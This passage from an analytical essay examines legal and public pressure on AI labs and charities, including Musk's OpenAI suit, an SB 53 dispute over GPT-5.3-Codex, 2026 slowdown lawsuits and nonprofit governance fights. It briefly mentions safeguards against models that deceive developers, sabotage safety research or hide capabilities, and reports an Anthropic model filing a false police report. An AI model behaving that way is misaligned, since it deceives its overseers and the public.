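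Musk's other actions fit this account. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. His company xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it stole trade secrets. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI appealed in July 2026 (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Gonzalez Rogers called the charity trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one.

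Musk asked for the damages to go to charity, but this is only limited evidence of good faith, because undoing OpenAI's structure would have severely weakened his competitor whoever got the money.

Musk probably had both a grievance and a commercial motive, but neither is evidence of whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. The twelve former employees made a similar argument about the nonprofit's importance, and most had much less to gain, although one, Todor Markov, had gone to work for Anthropic. OpenAI did argue in its defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff, but the jury didn't reach that question either.

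His motive matters more for what other insiders can learn from the case. Few people have both a plausible claim to standing and the money for a trial like this, and those who do will often be rivals or large investors. That is a good reason for charity law to rely on attorneys general, who don't compete with the labs.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the SEC became public. They complained about the company's employment and exit agreements, which had already caused a press scandal that May. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the commission.

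According to the letter, OpenAI's agreements banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC. They required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. The letter called for the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell current and former staff that they were free to report.

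This complaint should have passed the early tests easily. The agreements were recent, the rule was specific, and most of the proof would have been in the contracts themselves. The rule also covers privately held companies, as OpenAI was. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

No outcome of the complaint is public. The commission may have investigated and found nothing, decided that the problem was already fixed, or never taken the complaint up. OpenAI said in its defence that its whistleblower policy safeguarded legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. It had released most former staff from those terms in May, before the complaint, so the complaint did not cause that change.

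OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, three months after the letter about the SEC complaint became public. The letter may have contributed, but OpenAI had set up its hotline in March, and the "Right to Warn" letter had asked for better reporting channels in June. Because there were other possible causes and the SEC has made no statement, the complaint deserves at most a small share of the credit for the policy.

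### GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53

The first public allegation that a lab had broken California's SB 53 came in February 2026, a little over a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, an outside group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards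 in place before the release.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it was "confident in our compliance". In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

The dispute therefore involves two questions, the first of which is what the framework means. If a high cybersecurity rating alone is enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI's assessment of the model's autonomy is irrelevant. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

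If OpenAI's reading is correct, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's conclusion questionable, but an attorney general would need more evidence to prove a violation.

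The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it before the release. An ambiguous safeguard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can explain what it meant in the same week it launches the model. But a court might hesitate to punish a company for a reasonable reading of its own document, even if critics prefer another.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No outcome is public. Bonta sued OpenAI that November over the Hugging Face hack, but he relied on other laws.

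Even a successful case might have led to only a weak remedy, since SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is roughly a millionth of what OpenAI was worth that spring.

The complaint may even have encouraged OpenAI to make vaguer promises. Three months later, the company published the SB 53 framework that Not For Private Gain found less demanding. An accusation based on the Preparedness Framework's wording would have given OpenAI a good reason to make the new framework less demanding.

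### The lawsuit against slowing down

In a lawsuit filed in autumn 2026, customers accuse the labs of illegally agreeing to slow down. Nonprofits want nearly the opposite in another suit filed that autumn, which asks a judge to make the labs stop.

Four paying AI subscribers were the first to sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, they filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, and want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

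Antitrust cases usually involve higher prices, but the lawsuit described in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) is about getting less for the same price. For example, a customer who pays $20 a month might normally get a much better model every four months. If the companies agree to take eight months instead, the customer still pays $20 a month but gets less improvement for it. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

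The plaintiffs need to prove that there was an agreement, and their evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The complaint quotes Amodei's call for "industry-wide coordination", Musk's reply that "Dario is right", and Altman's statement that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees organised. They use the statement's remark about competitive pressure as evidence that the companies knew none of them would slow down alone.

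The companies' statements about a waiver may hurt them most. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Altman's answer that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. To the plaintiffs, this shows that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. One would also expect this from people who thought their safety conversations were lawful and wanted to be open about them.

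The plaintiffs will have a much better case if they get records showing that the companies agreed on dates, limits or amounts of computing power, because public agreement that AI should develop more slowly isn't an agreement to delay particular models.

The companies can't rely on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defence. So the Buist plaintiffs don't need to show that the labs' fears about AI are insincere, and they haven't tried to.

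The plaintiffs' biggest weakness is proving injury. They concede that the alleged slowdown hasn't yet affected the products customers use, since models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives, but it's hard to calculate an overcharge for a delay that hasn't happened. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge threw out an antitrust claim by ChatGPT subscribers who had accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. That ruling is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't settle this case because the alleged arrangement was different.

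The court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December 2026, and no ruling on the claim is public. Each company is still free to slow down on its own, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Congress may not grant an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

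### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court to stop them from developing or deploying more capable AI systems. The lawsuit also seeks to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The companies had discussed such limits but not adopted them.

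The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

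Standing could be contested. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's supreme court made this easier for organisations by ruling that a group can qualify if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. A group that already worked on AI safety might meet that test if it had to divert staff to deal with the labs' conduct, but probably not if it spent money only on preparing the lawsuit.

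No US statute plainly bans building AGI, so the nonprofits also have to show that the companies are breaking other laws in the process or that the practice is legally unfair.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the companies' own leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and cite Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Anthropic's November filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

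Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and these companies would find it awkward to argue that the danger is imaginary. But a warning about what AI might do isn't an admission that today's conduct is illegal. The executives can also say they gave the warnings because they take the risk seriously and are working on it. Actual incidents are better evidence of present harm, and the complaint describes several, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

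The remedy would be the hardest part. A judge would have to define "more capable", decide which experiments count as developing such a system, and supervise five of the world's richest companies. California judges can decline to issue orders under this law that would require them to make complicated economic policy. A judge might prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, which would be easier to write and enforce. An order also wouldn't bind developers outside the case, including the Chinese labs.

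Bot Mutiny reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. No ruling has become public since.

The customers and the nonprofits could, in theory, both win. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that slows down because a judge orders it to has not made such an agreement. The customers object to the companies deciding about safety together, and their lead lawyer, Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

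Both lawsuits give company lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop talking about danger. Amodei's essay is central to one case, and his estimate of the risk of catastrophe appears in the other. If executives become more guarded, legislators and the public will lose some of their best evidence about what the labs believe. But a company that sells shares also has a reason to disclose danger, because securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by leaving out the insurance warning.

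## What disputes inside nonprofits show

The newest lawsuits against AI labs are undecided, but several disputes at older nonprofits have ended. Nonprofits are a fair comparison for a lab with a charitable mission because similar charity law governs both and many of their staff joined for the mission.

The comparison with nonprofits fits OpenAI best, because a nonprofit controls it, and hardly fits Google or Meta. Even for OpenAI it has limits. The largest deal in the five disputes below was a $12.5 billion offer for the Hershey chocolate company, a small fraction of OpenAI's value. Staff at the nonprofits held no shares that could make them rich, whereas OpenAI's employees were about to sell theirs when the board fired Altman. The nonprofits also faced less competition. Only one organisation runs the internet's .org addresses, so it could wait months for a ruling without losing customers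 to a faster rival.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, manages web addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. Its parent is the Internet Society, another nonprofit. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt from the purchase.

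Some of the objectors came from inside these organisations. Marc Rotenberg, a founding board member of the registry and its former chair, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020). The society's Swiss chapter advised against any such sale without open consultation. Charities feared higher prices and an owner that might suspend their websites under pressure from governments or companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, organised an open letter that, by its own count, 871 organisations and 27,183 people signed. Common Dreams (2020) reports 64,000 individual signers across all the petitions against the sale.

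None of these people had a vote on the sale, and the society's trustees had approved it unanimously. But the registry's contracts required the consent of ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. ICANN could refuse only on reasonable grounds.

Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, supervised ICANN as a charity. He subpoenaed it on 23 January 2020 and wrote to it again on 15 April. His letter, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020), told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The letter arrived hours before ICANN's board was due to make its decision, and the board postponed it, according to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California’s Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020). On 30 April the board refused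 consent to the takeover.

ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) lists Becerra's letter as one reason for the refusal, but states that the letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". The board also objected to the debt, to Ethos's lack of experience and to its vagueness about when it would sell the registry on. These are substantial reasons, but ICANN had an interest in appearing independent. Andrew Sullivan, the society's chief executive, complained in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On* (Sullivan, 2020) that ICANN had proved "much more susceptible to political pressure" than it should be. The postponement suggests that the letter mattered, because a board that had already decided to refuse would have had less reason to delay when the attorney general told it to refuse.

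The campaign's influence on Becerra is harder to judge. EFF writes that "all of the noise", including a rally outside ICANN's offices, caught his attention. The rally was on 24 January, a day after the subpoena, so it can't have started his investigation. But more than 500 organisations had signed EFF's letter by the end of 2019, and Becerra later cited a letter from 824 nonprofits among the objections he had considered.

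The campaign also won concessions from Ethos. In February 2020 the firm offered to limit price rises and to create a council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. It proposed to make both promises binding by writing them into the registry's contract with ICANN. ICANN answered that the registry's own board would have to approve the council's members, and that ICANN didn't want to enforce the registry's duties to its users. If the decision had been up to Ethos and the society, the critics would probably have got only this compromise.

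ICANN's refusal stopped this sale but left the registry free to apply again. The Internet Society said only that the registry wasn't for sale "now". The trustees who had approved the deal kept their authority, and in June the ISOC Switzerland Chapter (2020) was still asking for better governance and more transparency.

### Sweet Briar College

In March 2015, the board of Sweet Briar, a women's college in Virginia, announced that it would close the college that August. It cited "insurmountable financial challenges" (WTVR, 2015). Within weeks, alumnae formed a group called Saving Sweet Briar and hired a law firm.

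Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the college's county, sued in the state's name, with the alumnae group's support. She argued that the college held its donations in trust for educating women and couldn't spend them on shutting down. Faculty members filed a second lawsuit, and students, parents and alumnae filed a third. A judge temporarily restricted what the college could do with its money. In June Virginia's supreme court held that trust law could apply to a college organised as a corporation, and sent Bowyer's case back to the judge.

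Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, had argued that Bowyer had no authority to bring her case. He then brought the parties together for nearly six weeks of mediation, according to American School & University's *Sweet Outcome*. The parties announced a deal on 20 June, and a judge approved it two days later.

Sweet Briar College stayed open after a settlement in Virginia. Under the settlement's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2015), at least 13 directors would resign, the president would leave, and the board would elect at least 18 new directors from the plaintiffs' nominees, enough for a majority. The group Saving Sweet Briar would deliver $12 million in donations for the coming year, and Attorney General Herring would consent to lifting restrictions on $16 million of the endowment.

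The change gets the top grade because the objectors' nominees took control of the board. The lawsuits very likely caused it, since the directors had shown no sign of reconsidering and had little other reason to give up their seats. The money was just as necessary, because a court could have forbidden the college to close but couldn't have paid the professors. No court decided whether closing the college would have been unlawful.

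### The Hershey Trust

The Milton Hershey School Trust pays for a boarding school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 it had more than half its assets in the Hershey chocolate company, where it held 77% of the shareholder votes. A bad year for chocolate could hurt the school, so the trustees planned to sell the company and spread the money across other investments.

The plan became public on 25 July 2002. Six former trustees, including Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, opposed it. So did the school's alumni association and many residents, who feared for local jobs and put up signs such as "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". The alumni had been trying since 1999 to win the right to sue the trust, but Pennsylvania's supreme court later ruled that they had no such right. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that attorneys general from several states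 had urged the court to keep the list of eligible plaintiffs short.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale and went to court on 12 August, although his office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify a few months earlier. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan temporarily forbade the trustees to commit to any sale. He thought that a buyer would probably cut jobs, that the school already had more income than it needed, and that nobody could undo a completed sale.

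An appeals court upheld the order by four votes to one. Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, wrote for the majority that Morgan needed only "apparently reasonable grounds" at this stage, and left open whether Fisher had the power to block a lawful sale to protect the public. Judge Pellegrini dissented, objecting that Fisher was acting almost as an extra trustee. He argued that if Fisher could intervene before the trustees had agreed on a sale, Fisher could take part in the decisions of every charity in the state.

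The night before the ruling, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including the $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reconstructs the dispute day by day, which helps to separate the effects of protest and litigation. On 7 August, after two weeks of protest and a meeting with Fisher, the trustees reaffirmed the sale. They abandoned it only after he had taken them to court. But they did so before their appeal was decided, even though many lawyers expected them to win it. The protests had worn them down, and their chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard. The lawsuit was probably necessary to stop the sale, but it may not have been enough without the protests.

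The dispute also led to changes of the top grade. That November, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale. A new state law required trustees who controlled a company in this way to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objected, the trustees would have to prove that the sale was necessary. The trust blocked further deals in 2007 and 2010, according to Fortune (2016).

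The objectors stopped the sale, but that may have been bad for the charity. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the day the plan to sell became public and fell to $65.00 when the trustees dropped it. Klick and Sitkoff compared these movements with what the wider market would have predicted. They estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, which was the largest shareholder and remained dependent on one company.

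Share prices don't measure what a factory is worth to a town, and Morgan had some reason to doubt that the school needed the money. But the trust's founding document named the school as its beneficiary and didn't mention the company's workers. Wrigley had also promised to keep the local factories open, and Hershey announced layoffs in 2007 even without a sale. Fisher, who had run television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs, lost the election. An attorney general who answers to voters may protect the people who vote in the state more carefully than the people the charity exists to help. Most of the people OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit don't vote in California or Delaware.

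### The Wikimedia Foundation

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, which volunteers write. In 2015 its executive director, Lila Tretikov, was pursuing a project called the Knowledge Engine, with a $250,000 grant from the Knight Foundation. The grant document described a "Search Engine by Wikipedia", but Tretikov told staff the project was not a search engine.

James Heilman, a doctor whom Wikipedia's volunteers had elected to the board, tried to settle the matter internally. In an email to the other directors, quoted in a timeline by the writer and Wikipedia editor Molly White, he opposed the grant and complained of a "serious lack of transparency". He later voted for it after what he described as pressure, including talk of removing directors. In December 2015 the board voted eight to two to remove him. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a director, angrily denied that Heilman's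 calls for transparency were the reason.

Staff had been unhappy for some time. At a meeting in November an employee, Asaf Bartov, challenged Tretikov's account of the project, but the directors told staff that they unanimously supported her. In a survey that 93% of employees answered, only 10% said they had confidence in senior leadership. Someone leaked the results to The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, and in January an employee asked at a public meeting why nobody was discussing the results.

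That month volunteers also held a vote of no confidence in Arnnon Geshuri, a newly appointed director. He had helped enforce an agreement not to recruit Apple's employees while working at Google. The vote went 292 to 22 against him. It had no legal force, but he resigned within weeks of his appointment.

In February 2016 the foundation published the grant agreement, and more employees criticised Tretikov openly. The directors held a series of closed meetings (The Signpost, *WMF in limbo as decision on Tretikov nears*, 2016). On 25 February they announced her resignation, although nobody had sued or complained to a regulator. Motherboard reported that the resignation followed "weeks of revolt on social media and Wikipedia mailing lists".

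Open dissent best explains Tretikov's departure. The board had supported her unanimously in November, after hearing many of the same complaints in private. By February the dispute was public, the grant agreement contradicted her account, and experienced staff were leaving. The board never fully explained why it changed its mind, so private reasons may also have contributed.

Replacing the executive director belongs in the top grade because it changed who held power, although most of the directors who had removed Heilman stayed. Volunteers elected Heilman to the board again in 2017. The change came too late to keep some staff. The Signpost (2016) reported that employees, including the head of human resources, were still leaving in March.

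Staff revolts at Wikimedia and OpenAI decided who would run each organisation. At Wikimedia the staff were the critics and wanted the chief executive removed, while OpenAI's staff wanted theirs reinstated. Labs may depend on their employees even more than Wikimedia does, but that helps a critic only if the other employees agree with the criticism.

### The Free Software Foundation

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to promote software that anyone may study, change and share. He resigned as its president and as a director in September 2019, after an outcry over his emails about an alleged victim of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On 21 March 2021 he announced that he was back on the board.

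Two days later critics published an open letter calling for Stallman and the entire board to go. About 3,000 people and dozens of organisations signed it. His supporters wrote their own letter, which more than 6,000 people signed. The software company Red Hat suspended its funding, a director resigned, and the executive director and two other senior managers announced they would leave. On 12 April the board defended its decision, and Stallman kept his seat.

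Within days of the critics' letter, the directors promised a formal, more open process for choosing directors, which would also apply to sitting directors, and gave staff the right to elect a board member. Given the timing, the protest probably caused these changes. The staff seat wasn't trivial, since Google's employees asked for one in 2018 and didn't get it, but it carried only one vote, which wasn't enough to remove Stallman.

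The foundation had little need to satisfy its critics. Most of its money came from individuals, many of whom admired Stallman, and corporate donors such as Red Hat supplied only a small part. Its ordinary members paid dues but couldn't vote the directors out. The critics also had no obvious legal claim, since a charity's board may generally choose an unpopular director.

### The five cases compared

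| Case | Objectors and steps | Outcome | Grade of change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .org, 2019–20 | Charities and some insiders campaign; California's attorney general tells ICANN to refuse | ICANN blocks the sale | Particular decision | The attorney general's letter, together with ICANN's own doubts |
| Sweet Briar, 2015 | Alumnae raise money; a county attorney, faculty, students and others sue | The college stays open under a new board | Who holds power | The lawsuits and the alumnae's money |
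| Hershey, 2002 | Residents and former trustees protest; the attorney general gets a court order | The trustees drop the sale, and ten later leave | Particular decision, then who holds power and legal duties | The court case and the protests together |
| Wikimedia, 2015–16 | A director objects privately; staff and volunteers dissent openly | The executive director resigns | Who holds power | Open dissent |
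| Free Software Foundation, 2021 | Critics publish an open letter; a funder and senior staff withdraw | Stallman stays; staff gain a board seat | Procedure | The open letter and departures |

### What separated success from failure

In the .org, Sweet Briar and Hershey disputes, the directors had announced a decision but not yet carried it out. The objectors could still stop it and could argue that the damage would be permanent, and the deadline made officials act quickly. Colins stressed that a sale of Hershey would be "irreversible" and would end the case before any court had considered its merits.

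Two cases don't fit this explanation. Wikimedia's board had accepted the disputed grant months before Tretikov resigned, and staff had no particular deadline. The Free Software Foundation's directors could have reversed Stallman's return at any meeting, but they chose not to. A pending, irreversible step seems to help mainly with formal action, because it gives a judge a reason to order a temporary halt. Publishing a model's weights would be such a step for an AI lab, since nobody can recall the copies. If a lab instead gradually moves staff from safety research to products, there is no obvious moment for a court to intervene.

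Support from an official also helped the objectors in those three cases, but Wikimedia's staff succeeded without it. At Sweet Briar, a county attorney acted while the attorney general was still disputing her right to sue, so objectors may not need the attorney general's support at the start.

The later history of the Hershey Trust shows why relying on officials is risky. Pennsylvania repeatedly investigated the trust over its governance, spending and board members' pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Yet Fortune (2016) reported that in 2016 the trust dismissed both an executive who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and its chief compliance officer, whose letter about the board's feuds had leaked. An attorney general can stop one sale much more easily than make a board behave well for years. The states that reviewed OpenAI's restructuring face the same problem.

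The foundation's dependence on the objectors best explains the outcome at Wikimedia, because it would have little to run without its volunteers and staff. Sweet Briar similarly needed its alumnae's donations. The campaigners against the .org sale had little economic power over the registry, since a charity that changes its web address risks losing visitors and email. The town of Hershey needed the chocolate company more than the trust needed the town. In the .org and Hershey disputes, an official's intervention made up for the objectors' lack of economic power.

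This explanation fits the Free Software Foundation less well, because it did depend on programmers and donors, and many of them objected. But others supported Stallman just as publicly, while opinion at Wikimedia was much less divided. Nine in ten of the Wikimedia staff who answered the survey wouldn't say they had confidence in their leaders, and the volunteers' vote against Geshuri was similarly lopsided. The three thousand signatures against Stallman put much less pressure on the Free Software Foundation's directors once twice as many people had signed a letter supporting him.

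## What studies of many cases show

It is easy to find an explanation that fits most of just five nonprofit disputes. Researchers who collect several hundred cases can include failures and check whether companies concede more often after heavy press coverage. They can also compare companies of similar size or in the same industry, which rules out some other explanations. But they can't read the board minutes of 200 companies, so they usually record something simple, such as whether a company conceded anything.

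Most such studies look at a single route. Comparing a success rate for boycotts from one study with a success rate for lawsuits from another would be a mistake even if both figures were correct, because people choose a route based on what they want to achieve.

### Easy and hard demands

Suppose that insiders make 200 demands of companies. Some are easy to meet, such as dropping an embarrassing clause from a contract. Others are hard, such as giving up control of the business. Insiders take most of the easy demands to the public and most of the hard ones to courts and regulators, with these invented results:

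| | Easy demands won | Hard demands won | All demands won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 of 100 |
| Formal actions | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 30 of 100 |

Formal action succeeds more often than public campaigns on both easy and hard demands. Public campaigns seem far more successful overall only because they take on so many easy demands. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each route had taken on 50 easy and 50 hard demands, public campaigns would have won 35 of the 100 and formal actions 45.

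A similar problem could distort a comparison of real disputes at AI labs. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements with almost no harm to its business, whereas the attorneys general wanted lasting powers over the company. Selection can also make formal action look more effective than it is, because lawyers turn away weak cases and a regulator with a small staff will probably pursue the complaints it expects to win.

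For a fair comparison, someone would have to rate how difficult each demand was, preferably without knowing the result, since almost any demand looks easy once a company has agreed to it.

### Boycotts and protests

Brayden King, who studies social movements and business, has done much of the statistical work on public pressure. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he analysed boycotts of US companies that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger when a company's reputation had already declined.

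*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) reports that past studies suggest at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because these studies leave out the ones that newspapers ignored, which presumably did worse. Reporters may also write more about a boycott when the company already seems likely to give in, in which case some of the coverage results from the coming concession rather than causing it.

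The word "concession" also covers very different responses. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that the group said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 over the television programmes the company sponsored, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". On the scale used for AI labs, that was a statement only. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) looked at 221 boycotts and found that companies commonly respond this way, by publicising more of their good works.

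Boycotts seem to work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, partly because the people boycotting a company often weren't its customers, as when an animal rights activist boycotts a fried chicken chain. But Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that in the 133 boycotts King studied, the targets' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national press coverage.

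King's 2011 article builds on a 2007 study he wrote with the sociologist Sarah Soule, which covers 342 protests against listed US companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they first worked out how its shares normally moved with the market, and then calculated an "abnormal return" for each day around the protest:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

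Here *a* and *b* describe the company's usual pattern over the previous 239 days. If a share normally matches the market exactly, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If that share rises 1% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is −1%.

The average cumulative abnormal return was about −1% over 26 trading days, from 20 days before the protest to five days after. When King and Soule removed cases that coincided with another important event, such as layoffs or an earnings announcement, the average shrank to −0.4%, just large enough for them to count it as statistically significant.

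Share prices fell about four percentage points further after protests about workers than after other protests, and about five and a half points further after protests about consumers. They also fell further when newspaper articles about the protest were longer. The number of protesters made no clear difference. Protests did less damage to companies that the press had already covered heavily, probably because investors already knew most of the bad news.

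These results cover only what investors did. King and Soule didn't measure whether the companies changed the practices people were protesting, and a company can easily tolerate a 1% fall in its share price.

### When press coverage changes a company's behaviour

In a 2008 study, Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales tested whether press coverage can reverse a company's decision. They examined cases from 1999 to 2002 in which Russian companies abused shareholders, for example by issuing cheap new shares to a controlling owner.

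The worst abuses attract the most coverage but also provoke the most resistance from people outside the press, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of coverage. The researchers got around this by looking at the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that took its complaints to the press. If two companies commit equally bad abuses and Hermitage owns shares in only one, that one will probably get more coverage. So if companies in Hermitage's portfolio also reverse their abuses more often, the coverage is a likely cause.

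Zingales reports in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal made a company five percentage points more likely to reverse an abuse. If companies would otherwise have reversed 30 of 100 abuses, one more article about each would have raised the number to about 35.

This method assumes that Hermitage influenced companies only through the press. But a determined shareholder can also lobby officials or go to court, and Hermitage may have invested in companies it thought it could change. If so, the estimated effect of newspaper coverage includes some of the effect of the fund's other work.

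The study also found that coverage works only when a company has broken a widely accepted social norm. This might explain why another large study found so little effect. Core, Guay and Larcker (2008) collected more than 11,000 press articles about US chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002 for *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*. They estimated what each executive would normally earn, given factors such as the company's size and performance, and called anything above that "excess pay". The press chose its targets fairly well, since negative articles were more closely related to excess pay than to total pay. But the study found no consistent evidence that criticised executives earned less afterwards, and no evidence that they were more likely to lose their jobs.

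Most people would agree that a company's owner shouldn't take other shareholders' property. People disagree much more about how many millions a successful executive deserves, and directors who approved the pay can defend it as the market rate.

Core and colleagues also show how easily a researcher can mistake coincidence for influence. An earlier study of 186 chief executives, by Johnson, Porter and Shackell, had found that pay rose less after a negative article. But very high pay tends to fall the next year anyway. An executive who usually gets $10 million might get $20 million in one exceptional year, be criticized in the press, and get $10 million again the year after. The articles would seem to have halved his pay, but it would have fallen without them. A researcher could make the same mistake about an AI lab that behaves unusually badly for a month, attracts an open letter and then returns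 to its normal behavior.

The study may understate the influence of the press because it couldn't detect pay packages that directors decided against for fear of headlines. But its finding about total pay has held up. *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation*, which covers 1992 to 2008, found that after more negative coverage, companies cut stock options, the most criticised kind of pay, but increased less controversial kinds such as salary, so overall pay didn't change. Looking only at stock options would have wrongly suggested that the coverage had reduced pay. Critics of OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract similarly suspect that the company changed the wording people had objected to but left the military about as free as before.

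### Who exposes fraud

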